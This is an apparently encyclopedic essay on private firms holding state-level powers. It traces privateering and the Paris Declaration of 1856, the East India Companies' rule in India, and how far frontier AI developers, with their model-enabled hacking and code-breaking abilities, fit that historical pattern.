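# Private firms with state-level capabilities: chartered companies, space launch, cyber-offense vendors and frontier AI developers

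## What it means for a private firm to hold a state-level capability

A state-level capability is a power to coerce, defend, spy or control vital infrastructure that normally only a few governments have. Private firms have held such powers for long stretches of modern history. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, European trading companies raised armies and governed provinces, and shipowners with a government's permission did much of the fighting at sea in return for a share of the plunder. Today one American company launches most of what the world puts into orbit, and other companies sell governments tools for breaking into phones. The developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may now have state-level capabilities too. States have dealt with such firms through charters, licenses, export laws, contracts, blacklists and takeovers, with very uneven results.

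The usual explanation for why a private firm with a state-level capability looks strange goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force. By this definition, a company with an army must be either the state's delegate or its rival. But the monopoly is fairly recent. Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) traces how European rulers, from the thirteenth century on, commissioned private warships, bought soldiers abroad and let companies make war, and how they gave up these practices only in the nineteenth century.

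### Four kinds of firm

The first of these firms were chartered companies, which a ruler or parliament created by formal grant. The grant gave a company the exclusive right to trade in some part of the world, and often much broader powers. The charter of the Dutch East India Company, for example, included the power "to make war, conclude treaties, acquire territories and build fortresses". The companies sold Asian goods to European buyers, and governments also came to depend on them, since some held part of the national debt. A company legally answered to the government that chartered it, but its officers were months away by sea. Historians use the term "company-state" for those that governed people and territory as well as trading.

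Space launch companies build and fly the rockets that put satellites, cargo and people into orbit. SpaceX dominates the business, with close to 80 percent of the mass launched worldwide in 2025, according to *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026). NASA and the American military and intelligence services depend on the company. That year, 72 percent of its launches carried satellites for its own internet network, Starlink, which serves households and has served Ukrainian troops at the front. SpaceX answers to the United States, which licenses its launches and buys many of them.

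A cyber-offense vendor sells spyware, intrusion services or exploits (programs that use a flaw in software to break into a device). Its customers are mainly governments, often ones whose police and intelligence agencies could not build such tools. The best-known vendor is NSO Group, founded in Israel, whose Pegasus program can read a phone's contents remotely. Vendors are accountable mainly to the state whose export law covers their sales, which for NSO has meant the Israeli defense ministry.

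Frontier AI developers train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China has several. They sell to almost everybody, from students to defense ministries, and each answers first to its home government. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) describes AI companies as beginning to rival states in political, economic and technical power. The economic comparison is the least informative here, because a company can be valued at more than a small country's annual output and still be unable to do anything that a state does.

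### Five tests

The working definition adopted here has five tests:

1. Few states can match the capability.
2. It bears directly on war, intelligence or vital infrastructure.
3. The firm operates the capability itself instead of handing it over to a buyer.
4. The firm can refuse to use it, or can turn it to another purpose.
5. The firm's home state cannot quickly replace it.

A firm that meets all five holds a state-level capability in the full sense. One that meets three or four holds something weaker, and it matters which ones are missing. Operation and refusal matter most. Thomson distinguishes owning the means of force from deciding on their use, which people often conflate as "control". In a modern army the state does both, while a pirate captain owns his ship and chooses his victims. In mixed cases, the state decides but a private party owns the ship, the rocket or the server, so national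 security depends partly on the owner's willingness to cooperate. Owners have not always cooperated; the Dutch East India Company at one point claimed the right to sell its territory to enemies of the Dutch Republic.

The same distinction applies to AI developers. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can cut off customers, including governments, but one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training and needed to run it) gives up that power, however capable the model is. Whether a state can replace what a firm provides depends on how much time it has. Almost any government could build almost anything in twenty years, but a state in the middle of a war has perhaps a few months.

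Five related concepts are easy to confuse with state-level capability. One is market power, the ability to set prices or keep rivals out. A firm with 90% of the soft drink market has a lot of market power but no leverage over any army. Another, broader concept is structural power, which the political economist Susan Strange defined as the capacity to shape the framework within which others must act, as opposed to the capacity to make them do something against their will. She located it in security, production, finance and knowledge. Marcuzzi and Terzi find SpaceX strong in all four. Their evidence is best for production, where they can count tonnes launched, and thinnest for finance, where they point to the capital that a dominant position attracts. A state-level capability tends to give a firm structural power over time, but a bank or a credit-rating agency can have structural power without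 a state-level capability.

Ordinary arms contracting fails on operation. A manufacturer builds a fighter aircraft, hands it over, and has no say in whether it flies. (Spare parts and software updates blur this, and a vendor that maintains a spyware customer's servers is in a very different position from one that sells an exploit and walks away.)

A state-owned enterprise can have the full capability without the independence of a private firm. The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation held 93 percent of its domestic launch market in 2025, by Marcuzzi and Terzi's figures, but the Chinese state owns it, so refusing the state's orders would be insubordination. State ownership comes in degrees. The Portuguese crown supplied 80 percent of the capital of its East India company and the French king supplied about a fifth of his, while the English and Dutch companies were privately funded.

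Lobbying is the concept most often mixed with state-level capability in the current literature on AI. Singh and Reuel define power as the ability to influence, constrain or enable the other side's actions, so they list lobbying against a bill, threatening to relocate and supplying cyber tools to an army in the same table. This definition is reasonable for mapping every way in which firms and governments affect each other, but it is too broad for deciding what kind of control a firm calls for. Tobacco companies, for example, have lobbied very effectively, but no one has proposed nationalizing them for defense reasons.

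### The forms of control

A charter creates both a firm and its privileges. Charters had to be renewed periodically, which let governments extract concessions each time, and Marcuzzi and Terzi believe this disciplined the companies more than any outside regulator did. A license is narrower. It is official permission, given in advance and on conditions, to do something otherwise forbidden, and the government enforces the conditions by threatening to withdraw it.

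Export control requires a firm to get permission before listed goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or persons. It can keep a capability from foreigners while leaving the firm's conduct at home largely unrestricted. Procurement gives a government influence as a customer. If it buys a large part of what a firm produces, it can write conditions into the contract, such as access to data or compatibility with a rival's equipment, but this leverage shrinks as other buyers appear.

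Nationalization transfers the firm, or its strategic assets, to state ownership, with or without payment. A government can instead take a minority stake, as the United States did in the chipmaker Intel. Marcuzzi and Terzi recommend a limited version of this for critical space firms, giving the state strategic rights but no role in daily operations. Governments have also put their own supervisors inside firms, blacklisted them, sued them and compelled them to take orders.

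Four questions make it possible to compare instruments as different as these:

1. Did the control change the firm's conduct?
2. Did it come before or after serious harm?
3. Did the activity move elsewhere?
4. Did the state keep the use of the capability?

Conduct comes first because a government can write rules without changing what a firm does. Timing matters because Marcuzzi and Terzi find that governments intervened against the chartered companies only when the problems caused by leaving them alone had become hard to ignore, since curbing a national champion meant losing ground to a rival power. Movement elsewhere covers relocation to another country, sale to another owner and a shift into unlicensed trade. Keeping the use of the capability matters because a government that destroys a dangerous firm removes the danger but also loses the army, the rocket or the model.

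### Privateers and the Paris Declaration of 1856

Privateering is a useful case for all four questions because it lasted about six centuries and then almost ended. A privateer was a privately owned ship sailing under a government commission to attack enemy shipping in wartime. Without the commission, the same act was piracy. Henry III of England issued the first commissions in 1243 and took half the proceeds. A letter of marque was originally a peacetime permit that let a merchant robbed at sea by foreigners take goods of equal value from any ship of the robber's nation. The two practices soon merged, and the term came to cover both.

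Rulers liked the arrangement because they were short of revenue and could disown a private expedition that caused trouble. Thomson reports that Francis Drake's plunder of Peru repaid his backers, including Queen Elizabeth I, 47 to 1. In the War of 1812 against Britain, 517 American privateers took about 1,300 ships worth an estimated $39 million. Privateers could ruin merchants and drive up insurance rates, but they were close to useless against the Royal Navy.

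Privateers meet the five tests only in part, and they illustrate control better than capability. They bore directly on war, their owners operated them, and their captains could stay in port or go after the wrong ships. They were also hard for a country with a weak navy to replace. But any state with a coast and some merchants could commission them, so they were never rare, and no single owner mattered much.

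For most of the period, states controlled privateers through licenses backed by a deposit. In 1681 France required a bond of 15,000 livres and at least six guns on board, and it capped ransoms. During the Seven Years' War (1756–63), some British privateers seized ships that Britain's own prize courts, which ruled on captures, had just released. The government responded in 1758, as insurers' losses mounted, by setting a minimum size for privateers and demanding adequate security. This got rid of the small converted fishing boats, which were the worst offenders, and the larger ships behaved better. But by 1803, according to Thomson, neither England nor France could control the privateers nominally under its command, and that year was the most lawless in modern maritime warfare.

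Britain, France, Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire signed the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, usually known as the Paris Declaration, on April 16, 1856, at the end of the Crimean War, in which Britain and France had fought Russia. Its first article abolished privateering. The second and third protected enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships, except for contraband, meaning war supplies. The fourth made a blockade legally binding only if it was actually enforced. The declaration bound only the states that joined it, and the signatories agreed that a state must accept all four articles or none.

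The ban controlled conduct far better than licensing had. Thomson reviews the maritime wars up to 1898 and finds no case in which one party to the ban sent privateers against another. The Confederacy commissioned privateers in the American Civil War, but it had never joined the ban. Chile had joined, but it was legally free to use privateers against Spain in 1865 because Spain had not accepted the article prohibiting them. Prussia announced a "volunteer navy" in 1870 that looked much like privateering, but never formed it.

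The evidence suggests that the Declaration's ban on privateering mattered for countries with small navies, though the strongest naval powers had already stopped using privateers. By 1856 neither Britain nor France had commissioned one for more than forty years, and France, with the world's second-strongest navy, had less and less need of them. *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013), by the historian Jan Martin Lemnitzer, argues that privateering was still central to American strategy for a war with Britain, rather than an anachronism. As the Crimean War began, London learned that Russia was seeking permission to commission American citizens as privateers, and five years after the Declaration the Confederacy turned to privateering at once.

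Whether abolition came too late also depends on which harm is considered. It came centuries late for the neutral merchants who had lost their ships since the Middle Ages, but in time for the threat British ministers had in mind, an American assault on the world's largest merchant fleet. *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, Hattendorf's (2015) review of Lemnitzer's book of that name, sums up the Declaration as a deliberate attempt to isolate the United States and force it to give up privateering.

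Before the 1856 Declaration, privateers could easily sail for countries other than their own. When France went to war with Britain in 1793, its minister in Charleston signed up American citizens as privateers. During the Latin American wars of independence, Americans sailed under the commissions of the new republics and attacked ships of countries the United States was at peace with. But a privateer needs a port in which to fit out, take on supplies and sell its captures, so governments could hinder privateering by closing their ports. Once the American government began enforcing its neutrality in August 1793, no further French privateers fitted out in its harbors. The Declaration had the same effect on a much larger scale. In Lemnitzer's view, it ended privateering by closing most of the world's ports to privateers, so that even a country outside the agreement would have had few places to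 send its captures.

The work of seizing enemy merchant ships moved into the regular navies. In 1898 Spain kept its legal right to issue letters of marque, but organized merchant ships as auxiliary cruisers under naval command instead. The Declaration still allowed warships to seize an enemy's merchant vessels. Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister, had used this point to argue for the ban to Queen Victoria, since Britain had the most trade for privateers to attack and a navy large enough to do whatever privateers could do. The strong naval powers therefore kept the capability and gave up only the contractors. The ban gave merchant seamen only limited protection. Hattendorf notes that in 1870 Otto von Bismarck answered what he saw as French violations of the Declaration by claiming an unlimited right of reprisal against French trade, and that Germany used the same reading of the law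 to justify its unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

The ban was a much worse bargain for a weak naval power, as the United States argued. According to Crawford, a historian at the US Naval History and Heritage Command, President Franklin Pierce reasoned that America, with many merchant ships and few warships, would lose its main means of hurting a maritime enemy and remain fully exposed to that enemy's fleet. Secretary of State William Marcy offered to accept the ban if the signatories would also protect private property at sea from capture by navies. France, Prussia and the Netherlands were among those in favor, but Britain resisted, and a new American president, James Buchanan, suspended the talks in 1857.

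Most other governments signed, because the package gave them something they had wanted for generations. Neutral states had long suffered from British searches of their ships, and Britain now gave up its claim to enemy goods on board in return for the end of privateering. By March 1858, on Thomson's count, 42 of the 46 states invited had joined. Spain and Mexico accepted everything except the article on privateers, Uruguay's assent still awaited its legislature, and the United States stayed out. (Later totals vary: Crawford gives 45 accessions, while lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856*, a legal reference page, lists 65 parties.)

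The American refusal to join the Declaration mattered little, which is perhaps the best evidence that the ban held for reasons other than signatures. The United States never commissioned another privateer after the War of 1812. In 1861, with Confederate privateers threatening Northern trade, it offered to join without Marcy's condition, but withdrew the offer when Britain made clear that this would not bind the South. In 1898 it announced that it would follow the Declaration in its war with Spain. Crawford finds that it accepted the abolition of privateering only by implication, when in 1961 it ratified a UN convention whose definition of a warship excludes private ones. The Constitution still lets Congress grant letters of marque, and a later statute would override the treaty in American law.

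Some American politicians want to use that power again, this time on computer networks. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026) presented a bill that would let the president commission private hackers against foreign attackers. As in France in 1681, holders would post a bond and forfeit it if they broke the conditions. They would also have to log everything they did, and the president could set aside up to 15 percent of recovered assets for bounties. The bill did not advance. Four weeks later President Donald Trump signed a memorandum setting up a different program. In this program, private firms help federal law enforcement disrupt foreign criminal organizations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

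The press called the participants cyber privateers, but Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*, thinks the label is wrong. Vetted firms would act as agents of the government, and a director from the Justice Department and another from Homeland Security would both have to approve every operation. The contract may require a bond of at least one million dollars. The legal basis is an exception for law enforcement in the main US anti-hacking statute, and no court has ruled on whether it covers a private company. In Thomson's terms, the structure is still that of privateering, because the government makes the decision and private firms supply the means. But the firms would receive no prize, and Hardy doubts that those with the necessary talent will take on the legal risk without one.

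## The governing and military powers of the East India Companies

The English and Dutch East India Companies had permanent capital, exclusive trading rights over half the globe and, eventually, more subjects than the countries that had chartered them, whereas a privateer usually had one ship and a commission for one war. Both companies pass all five tests for a state-level capability, but the English company took about a century and a half to do so. Its first charter granted hardly any of the powers it became famous for.

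### The charters of 1600 and 1602

Queen Elizabeth I granted the English charter on December 31, 1600, to the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and merchants. Most of it concerns trade. According to the summary in the calendar of state papers on British History Online, the Company received the sole right among the queen's subjects to trade with the East Indies for fifteen years, and it could license others to go. An Englishman who went without a license forfeited his ship and cargo, half to the queen and half to the Company, and stayed in prison until he gave a £1,000 bond not to do it again. The members elected a governor and 24 directors every year. They could make by-laws that agreed with English law and punish offenders by fine or imprisonment, but the charter did not set up courts.

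The charter let the merchants defend themselves. *The Constitution of the First English East India Company*, a chapter of an older history, notes that they could send out six ships and six smaller vessels a year, armed with cannon, unless the queen needed them. The monopoly excluded any port held by a friendly Christian ruler, unless he agreed. The Crown could end the grant on two years' notice if it brought the realm no profit.

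The calendar lists no power to build forts, make treaties or declare war. Marcuzzi and Terzi date the treaty and war powers from 1600, which looks too early. In *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, Srivastava (2022) reads the first charter as letting the Company fight with the Crown's ships, but attributes the larger powers to later grants. In 1661 the Company gained the right to raise forces, choose their commanders and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 it received Bombay, which Charles II had acquired from Portugal as part of a dowry, and in 1677 it gained the right to mint money.

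The Dutch company had most of this from the beginning. Its founders were officials as much as merchants: as *The Rise of the Company-State* describes, the Dutch government pushed a number of smaller trading companies into a merger. The States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, issued the charter on March 20, 1602. Reynders (2009), in *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*, gives the text in English. Its main clauses on power are these:

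- For 21 years nobody else could sail from the Dutch provinces east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Strait of Magellan, on pain of losing ship and cargo.
- The Company could make contracts with Asian princes, in the name of the States General, to build forts and strongholds.
- It could appoint governors, keep armed forces and install judges.
- These officers swore loyalty to both the States General and the Company. The States General had to ratify their appointments, and they could bring complaints to it directly.
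- If anyone cheated or mistreated the Company's people, it could recover the loss by whatever means suited the circumstances.
- When the Company captured enemy ships that had attacked it, it deducted its own damages before the state took a share.
- The state could not use the Company's ships, cannon or ammunition without the Company's consent.

The last clause gave the Company a legal right to refuse the state the use of its ships. The Dutch state, then at war with Spain, was promising not to commandeer what would become the strongest fleet in Asian waters. For its part, the Company paid the States General 25,000 Flemish pounds. The States General invested the money in the Company's first ten-year account, taking on the profit or loss itself, so the government that supervised the Company was also one of its investors.

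Summaries of this charter often include a power to make war, and the older history adds the coining of money. Neither power appears explicitly in Reynders's translation. The company was armed, had a monopoly to enforce and a right to compensation, and faced Portuguese competitors at every port, so it hardly needed a separate clause on war. From the start, it acted as if the charter had given it that power.

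### Why rulers gave these powers away

Rulers gave the companies these powers mainly because of cost. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, point out that European rulers of the time could barely govern their own countries, let alone pay for fleets on the other side of the world. England was the first major state to establish a permanent public debt, and it did so only in 1694. Merchants had the money, and granting a monopoly was the cheapest way for a ruler to get them to risk it. If a voyage failed, the investors bore the loss instead of the treasury.

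Distance made delegation hard to avoid. A letter took about five months to reach Asia, so someone there had to be able to negotiate, judge and fight. A company was also more flexible than a royal governor. Phillips and Sharman argue that its agents could present themselves as allies to one Asian ruler and as humble petitioners to another without compromising their own monarch's dignity.

Marcuzzi and Terzi also cite deniability, which rulers had valued in privateers too. In practice, deniability was less effective than it sounds. When the London merchants first asked for privileges in 1599, Elizabeth's Privy Council refused, to avoid spoiling peace talks with Spain, and the merchants got their charter only after the talks had failed. Her ministers evidently did not expect Spain to believe that the company was independent of the queen.

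### How the English company came to rule Bengal

For its first 150 years the English company was a minor armed presence in India, and it treated the Mughal emperors, who ruled most of the subcontinent, with great deference. By 1690 it had set up a trading post at Calcutta, in Bengal. In 1717 Emperor Farrukhsiyar granted it a trading license, and ten years later goods from Bengal made up 70 percent of its trade.

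By the 1750s the Mughal empire was breaking up, and Bengal's governor, the nawab, ruled more or less independently. In 1756 Nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, recaptured the town in January 1757. He defeated the nawab at Plassey in June, largely because one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed to hold back his troops. The Company then made Mir Jafar nawab. Srivastava puts the gains from Plassey at £232 million in today's money.

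The Company gained a client ruler at Plassey, but its victory at the Battle of Buxar in October 1764 put it beyond serious challenge in the region. Its army beat the combined forces of Mir Qasim (a later nawab, whom it had also installed and then driven out), the ruler of neighboring Awadh, and the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two adjoining provinces, Bihar and Orissa. The Company, which had until then lived on trade, could now pay for both its Indian goods and its soldiers with taxes from the people it governed.

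Clive wrote that year that the Company must become nawab "in Fact, if not in Name". He preferred to keep a puppet nawab, since other European traders might refuse to pay an English company what they would pay an Indian prince. By 1769 he had dropped the pretense and told Parliament that the Company was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain together, with twenty million people, an income of between five and six million pounds a year and an army of fifty thousand men.

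Clive was making a case, and his figures are probably too high. Srivastava counts ten million people under the new tax regime in Bengal in 1765, half of Clive's number. Still, the British government's own revenue was then only about twice what Clive claimed for the Company, and Britain's peacetime army, spread across the whole empire, also had about fifty thousand men. By the early 1800s the Company had about 260,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, roughly twice as many as the British army had.

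### The control problem at two levels

In a principal-agent relationship, as economists use the term, a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about the work and has interests of his own. Principals usually try to keep agents honest by choosing them carefully, watching them, rewarding results and punishing misconduct. The East India Company had two layers of this relationship. The state was the principal of the directors in London, and the directors were the principals of the employees in Asia, whom the Company called servants.

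The government could easily find out what the directors were doing, since they worked a short distance from Parliament, but it needed their money. Odegard (2022), in *Companies in the Early Modern World*, cites the historian Michael Wagner's finding that five English chartered companies together brought in at least a third of British customs revenue between 1688 and 1763. From 1767 the East India Company also agreed to pay £400,000 a year in place of any public claim on the taxes of Bengal. The directors also had many friends in Parliament and could bargain. In 1769 the Crown asked for the commander of a royal ship bound for India to have a vote in the Company's councils there. The directors refused him a general vote on war and peace and allowed him a say only where the king's own forces would fight.

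The main obstacle to governing Calcutta from London was the time messages took to arrive. If the council in Bengal started a war in January, the directors would hear of it around June, and their order to stop would arrive around November. By then the peace might already be signed. Appointments were the one decision the directors could make before the ship left, so they fought harder for the right to make them than for almost anything else. They could also dismiss people, as they did the entire Bengal Council in 1732, but a dismissal arrived at least as late as any other order.

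The career of Warren Hastings, governor-general from 1773 to 1785, exposed both weaknesses. In June 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove him for imprisoning the raja of Benares. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October because they were impressed by his progress in the war against the Marathas. The directors had also told him to stay out of quarrels between Indian states, which they called "Country Powers". When he intervened in Delhi in 1784, he said the instruction did not apply because the Mughal emperor was too feeble to count as a power.

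### Private trade as an example

The Company paid its junior servants very little but let them trade on their own account. To the directors in London, this was a clever answer to the agency problem. They could not tell from a letter whether a man in Bengal was lazy or unlucky, but a man with his own money in the Asian trade had good reason to learn the markets and keep the ports open. He could also buy shares in the Company. Phillips and Sharman consider the English company especially good at aligning its employees' interests with its own. The sociologist Emily Erikson, whom Odegard cites, goes further and claims that employees who exceeded what the rules allowed helped the Company, because their private voyages connected more of its trading network.

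The Dutch company was stricter about private trade, but its employees engaged in it anyway. Odegard, who has worked on the company's records, describes family networks inside it that operated like merchant firms and did much of their business illegally. The Hudson's Bay Company, which held the English fur-trade monopoly in North America, searched its supply ships and opened private letters. The Portuguese crown ran its Asian trade through royal officials appointed for three years at a time. Because these officials had no stake in the king's revenue, they often used their terms to take it for themselves.

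The English solution broke down in Bengal. The emperor's grant of 1717 had freed the Company's goods from customs duties, and its servants began to use Company passes for private goods too, including salt and tobacco that never left the province. This cost the nawab revenue and let them undersell Indian merchants, who paid the full duties. The nawab, Mir Qasim, complained, and in 1763 he abolished the duties for everyone. The Company's council in Calcutta, whose members were themselves private traders, insisted that Indian merchants must keep paying. The war that led to Buxar followed within months. In February 1764 the directors ordered their servants to give up the inland trade, but the fighting had begun the previous summer.

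The arrangement had aligned interests well enough while only trade was at stake. Once the Company had an army, its employees could use it to protect their private profits while the shareholders paid for the soldiers. Phillips and Sharman's favorable verdict therefore fits the Company of 1700 much better than the Company of 1763.

### The famine of 1769–70

The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, four years after the Company had taken over tax collection there, and the famine was at its worst in 1770. Hastings reported in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, and the usual figure of ten million deaths comes from his report. Rajat Datta and some other modern historians think that figure is much too high, but there was no census to settle the matter.

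Critics accuse the Company of turning a bad harvest, caused by drought, into a catastrophe, and the best evidence is in its own accounts. Hastings admitted that net tax collections were higher in 1771 than in 1768 because officials had kept them up by force. William Wilson Hunter, a British official who went through the district records a century later, found that the Company had remitted less than five percent of the land tax in the famine year and added ten percent for the next. Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), partly blamed restrictions that the Company's servants had imposed on the rice trade. Contemporaries also accused individual servants of buying up grain and holding it for a higher price. This is harder to establish than the taxation, and historians still dispute how many deaths to attribute to either.

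The Company's incentives were bad at every level. A ruler who expects to govern a province for generations has some reason to spare its farmers in a bad year, whereas the Company's employees hoped to go home rich within a few years and its shareholders, who lived in Europe, expected a dividend. By 1772 corruption, wars and the loss of its American tea sales to Dutch smugglers had left the Company short of money, and it had to ask the government for a loan. Parliament used this opportunity to pass a series of laws to supervise the Company, beginning in 1773.

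### Whose power was it?

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the state delegated this authority to the Company or the Company held it independently. On the delegation view, the Company governed because the Crown and Parliament let it, and they could take the powers back. In *The Company-State* (2011), Philip Stern argues that the Company was a government in its own right as early as the seventeenth century. As Odegard summarizes it, the Company had its own internal politics, and its authority came partly from Asian rulers, above all the Mughal emperor, whose grants no English king could revoke.

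The directors' letters are good evidence for Stern's reading. In the 1680s the directors wrote that the authority of Crown and Parliament ended at the borders of England, Wales and the town of Berwick. They told their agents to accept Mughal grants in the name of the Company, not of the English nation. In 1689 they told their council in Bombay that tax revenue "must make us a nation in India". The English courts took a different view. In 1684, judges upheld the Company's monopoly against an unlicensed trader named Thomas Sandys, but traced it to the king's sole power over trade, war and peace. They then made their position less clear by quoting the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius to the effect that long possession creates a right.

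Srivastava's study is the most systematic attempt to find out what the Company itself believed. It draws on records of all 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, which the British Library had only recently allowed researchers to photograph. For the years from 1750 to 1775, Srivastava counted how often the Company's sovereignty came up as an item of business at directors' meetings. The directors usually spoke of their "rights", so the count depends on reading each item in context, and a search for the word "sovereignty" would have missed most of these discussions.

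The discussions cluster around peace settlements with the French and the Dutch, then the tax grant of 1765, and they peak in 1773, when Parliament was debating how to regulate the Company. Srivastava concludes that negotiating with other powers taught the directors to think of themselves as a power too. Their petitions went from defending the Company's "rights, privileges, and inheritances" in 1698, when it was fighting off a rival company, to mentioning only rights in 1772. By then, on this account, the Company regarded its sovereignty as its own and no longer as a favor from the Crown.

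The shift in language is real, but it is equally consistent with the more modest conclusion that the directors were holding the state to a bargain. Any company threatened by a regulatory bill will talk about its rights, and in 1773 the directors still appealed to their charter, the law of the land and the public faith of the nation. Hastings's position is better evidence for Srivastava's case, because he maintained that the Company's rights over Benares came from the law and custom of the Mughal empire, not from any act of Parliament.

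Parliament resolved in 1773 that the East India Company's civil and military powers belonged by right to the state. At Warren Hastings's impeachment trial, which opened in 1788, the politician Edmund Burke called the Company a "subordinate sovereign", meaning that it was sovereign over the people it ruled but subordinate to the country that had entrusted it with power. This describes the Company's legal position in Britain quite well, but in India the Company held Bengal with its own army, which it paid from Bengal's taxes. Although the state could change the law quickly, it could not have governed Bengal without the Company's officers.

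### Why company-states flourished and declined

Phillips and Sharman compare the English and Dutch companies with the other ways Europeans tried to trade and conquer overseas. Unarmed merchants had to buy protection or go without it, while the companies supplied their own force and could use it against competitors. Partnerships formed for a single voyage broke up when a ship sank or the price of pepper fell, but a company with permanent capital could survive such losses and keep trading. Royal enterprises were also permanent and armed, but kings interfered with the merchants. The French crown promised investors secure capital and control over management, and soon broke both promises. Shares in the French enterprise became so unattractive that nobles could settle fines by buying them.

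Odegard objects that Phillips and Sharman never say at what point a chartered company becomes a company-state. Odegard also objects that the Dutch West India Company, which had the same legal form and more capital than any other company of the seventeenth century, failed badly in the Atlantic. This suggests that conditions in Asia explain at least part of the East India Companies' success. In explaining the Dutch East India Company's success, Odegard gives more weight to force and patience. The company paid very poor dividends in its early decades and spent the money on ships and soldiers, which it used to seize the places where spices grew and the straits they had to pass through. In the 1620s it sent 145 ships to Asia and brought only 75 back, because the rest stayed to trade and fight there.

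The companies began to decline in the late eighteenth century, and Phillips and Sharman's *Outsourcing Empire* gives three reasons. A chain of ports could turn a profit, but governing millions of people and defending them against other empires used up the income from trade. For most of the century, the Dutch company's administrative costs exceeded its trading revenue. European states also needed the companies less because they had learned to tax, borrow and send armies overseas themselves. Finally, as people came to think of government and business as separate spheres, a firm that did both lost its legitimacy.

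The Dutch company was bankrupt by 1800, and the British government took over direct rule of India in 1858. The Hudson's Bay Company, which had a vast territory but far fewer people to govern, surrendered its governing powers to Canada in 1870 and carried on as an ordinary business.

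## How far frontier AI developers fit the pattern

The English East India Company took about 150 years to become a military power in India. AI developers have moved much faster. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Nine months later the National Security Agency (NSA), which eavesdrops and breaks codes for the United States, was using a model that its developer considered too dangerous for general release. The five tests give different results for developers that publish the weights of their best models than for those that keep them secret, as the leading American developers do.

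### Hacking ability

It is hard to check whether few states can match a capability, because intelligence agencies do not publish what they can do. The best public evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and withheld from the public because of its skill at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access, with up to $100 million in free use, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. About 40 organizations took part initially, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Anthropic named only 12 of them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, classifies this as differential access, meaning that only some users get a capability.

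An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit for it. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on both skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). For writing exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The skeptics who had seen no difference between the two models had relied on an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

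The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organizations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. That could be because the model was better or because everyone was suddenly spending a lot of money on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software whose maintainers had already used several other AI scanners. Epoch AI concludes that the model may be as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it.

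Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on two simulated company networks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones. On one network, it was the only model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute could not establish whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and the reporter Tom Quinn stressed this limit.

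This evidence doesn't compare a model with a state. The NSA and its Chinese counterpart also employ elite researchers, and they probably have exploits that no benchmark covers. But most governments have few such people or none, while a developer can run as many copies of its model as it has chips for. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated corporate attack at about £65, using the public models of early 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026), a study of countries that depend on foreign AI, cites that figure. It also reports that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for such models. Few states could match the leading developers soon, so those developers pass the test.

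### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

Code-breaking is better evidence than hacking, because it has traditionally been the work of a few governments. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. The other worked against a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full cipher. Cryptographers attack such versions to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Neither attack affected any system in use.

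In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies had reported them to the US government, but the statement did not name the algorithms or disclose the methods used to find the flaws. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses, and both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

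Three days earlier, the NSA and two other federal offices had confirmed that American companies had disclosed such discoveries, but the offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, still lost more than a fifth of its value, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*.

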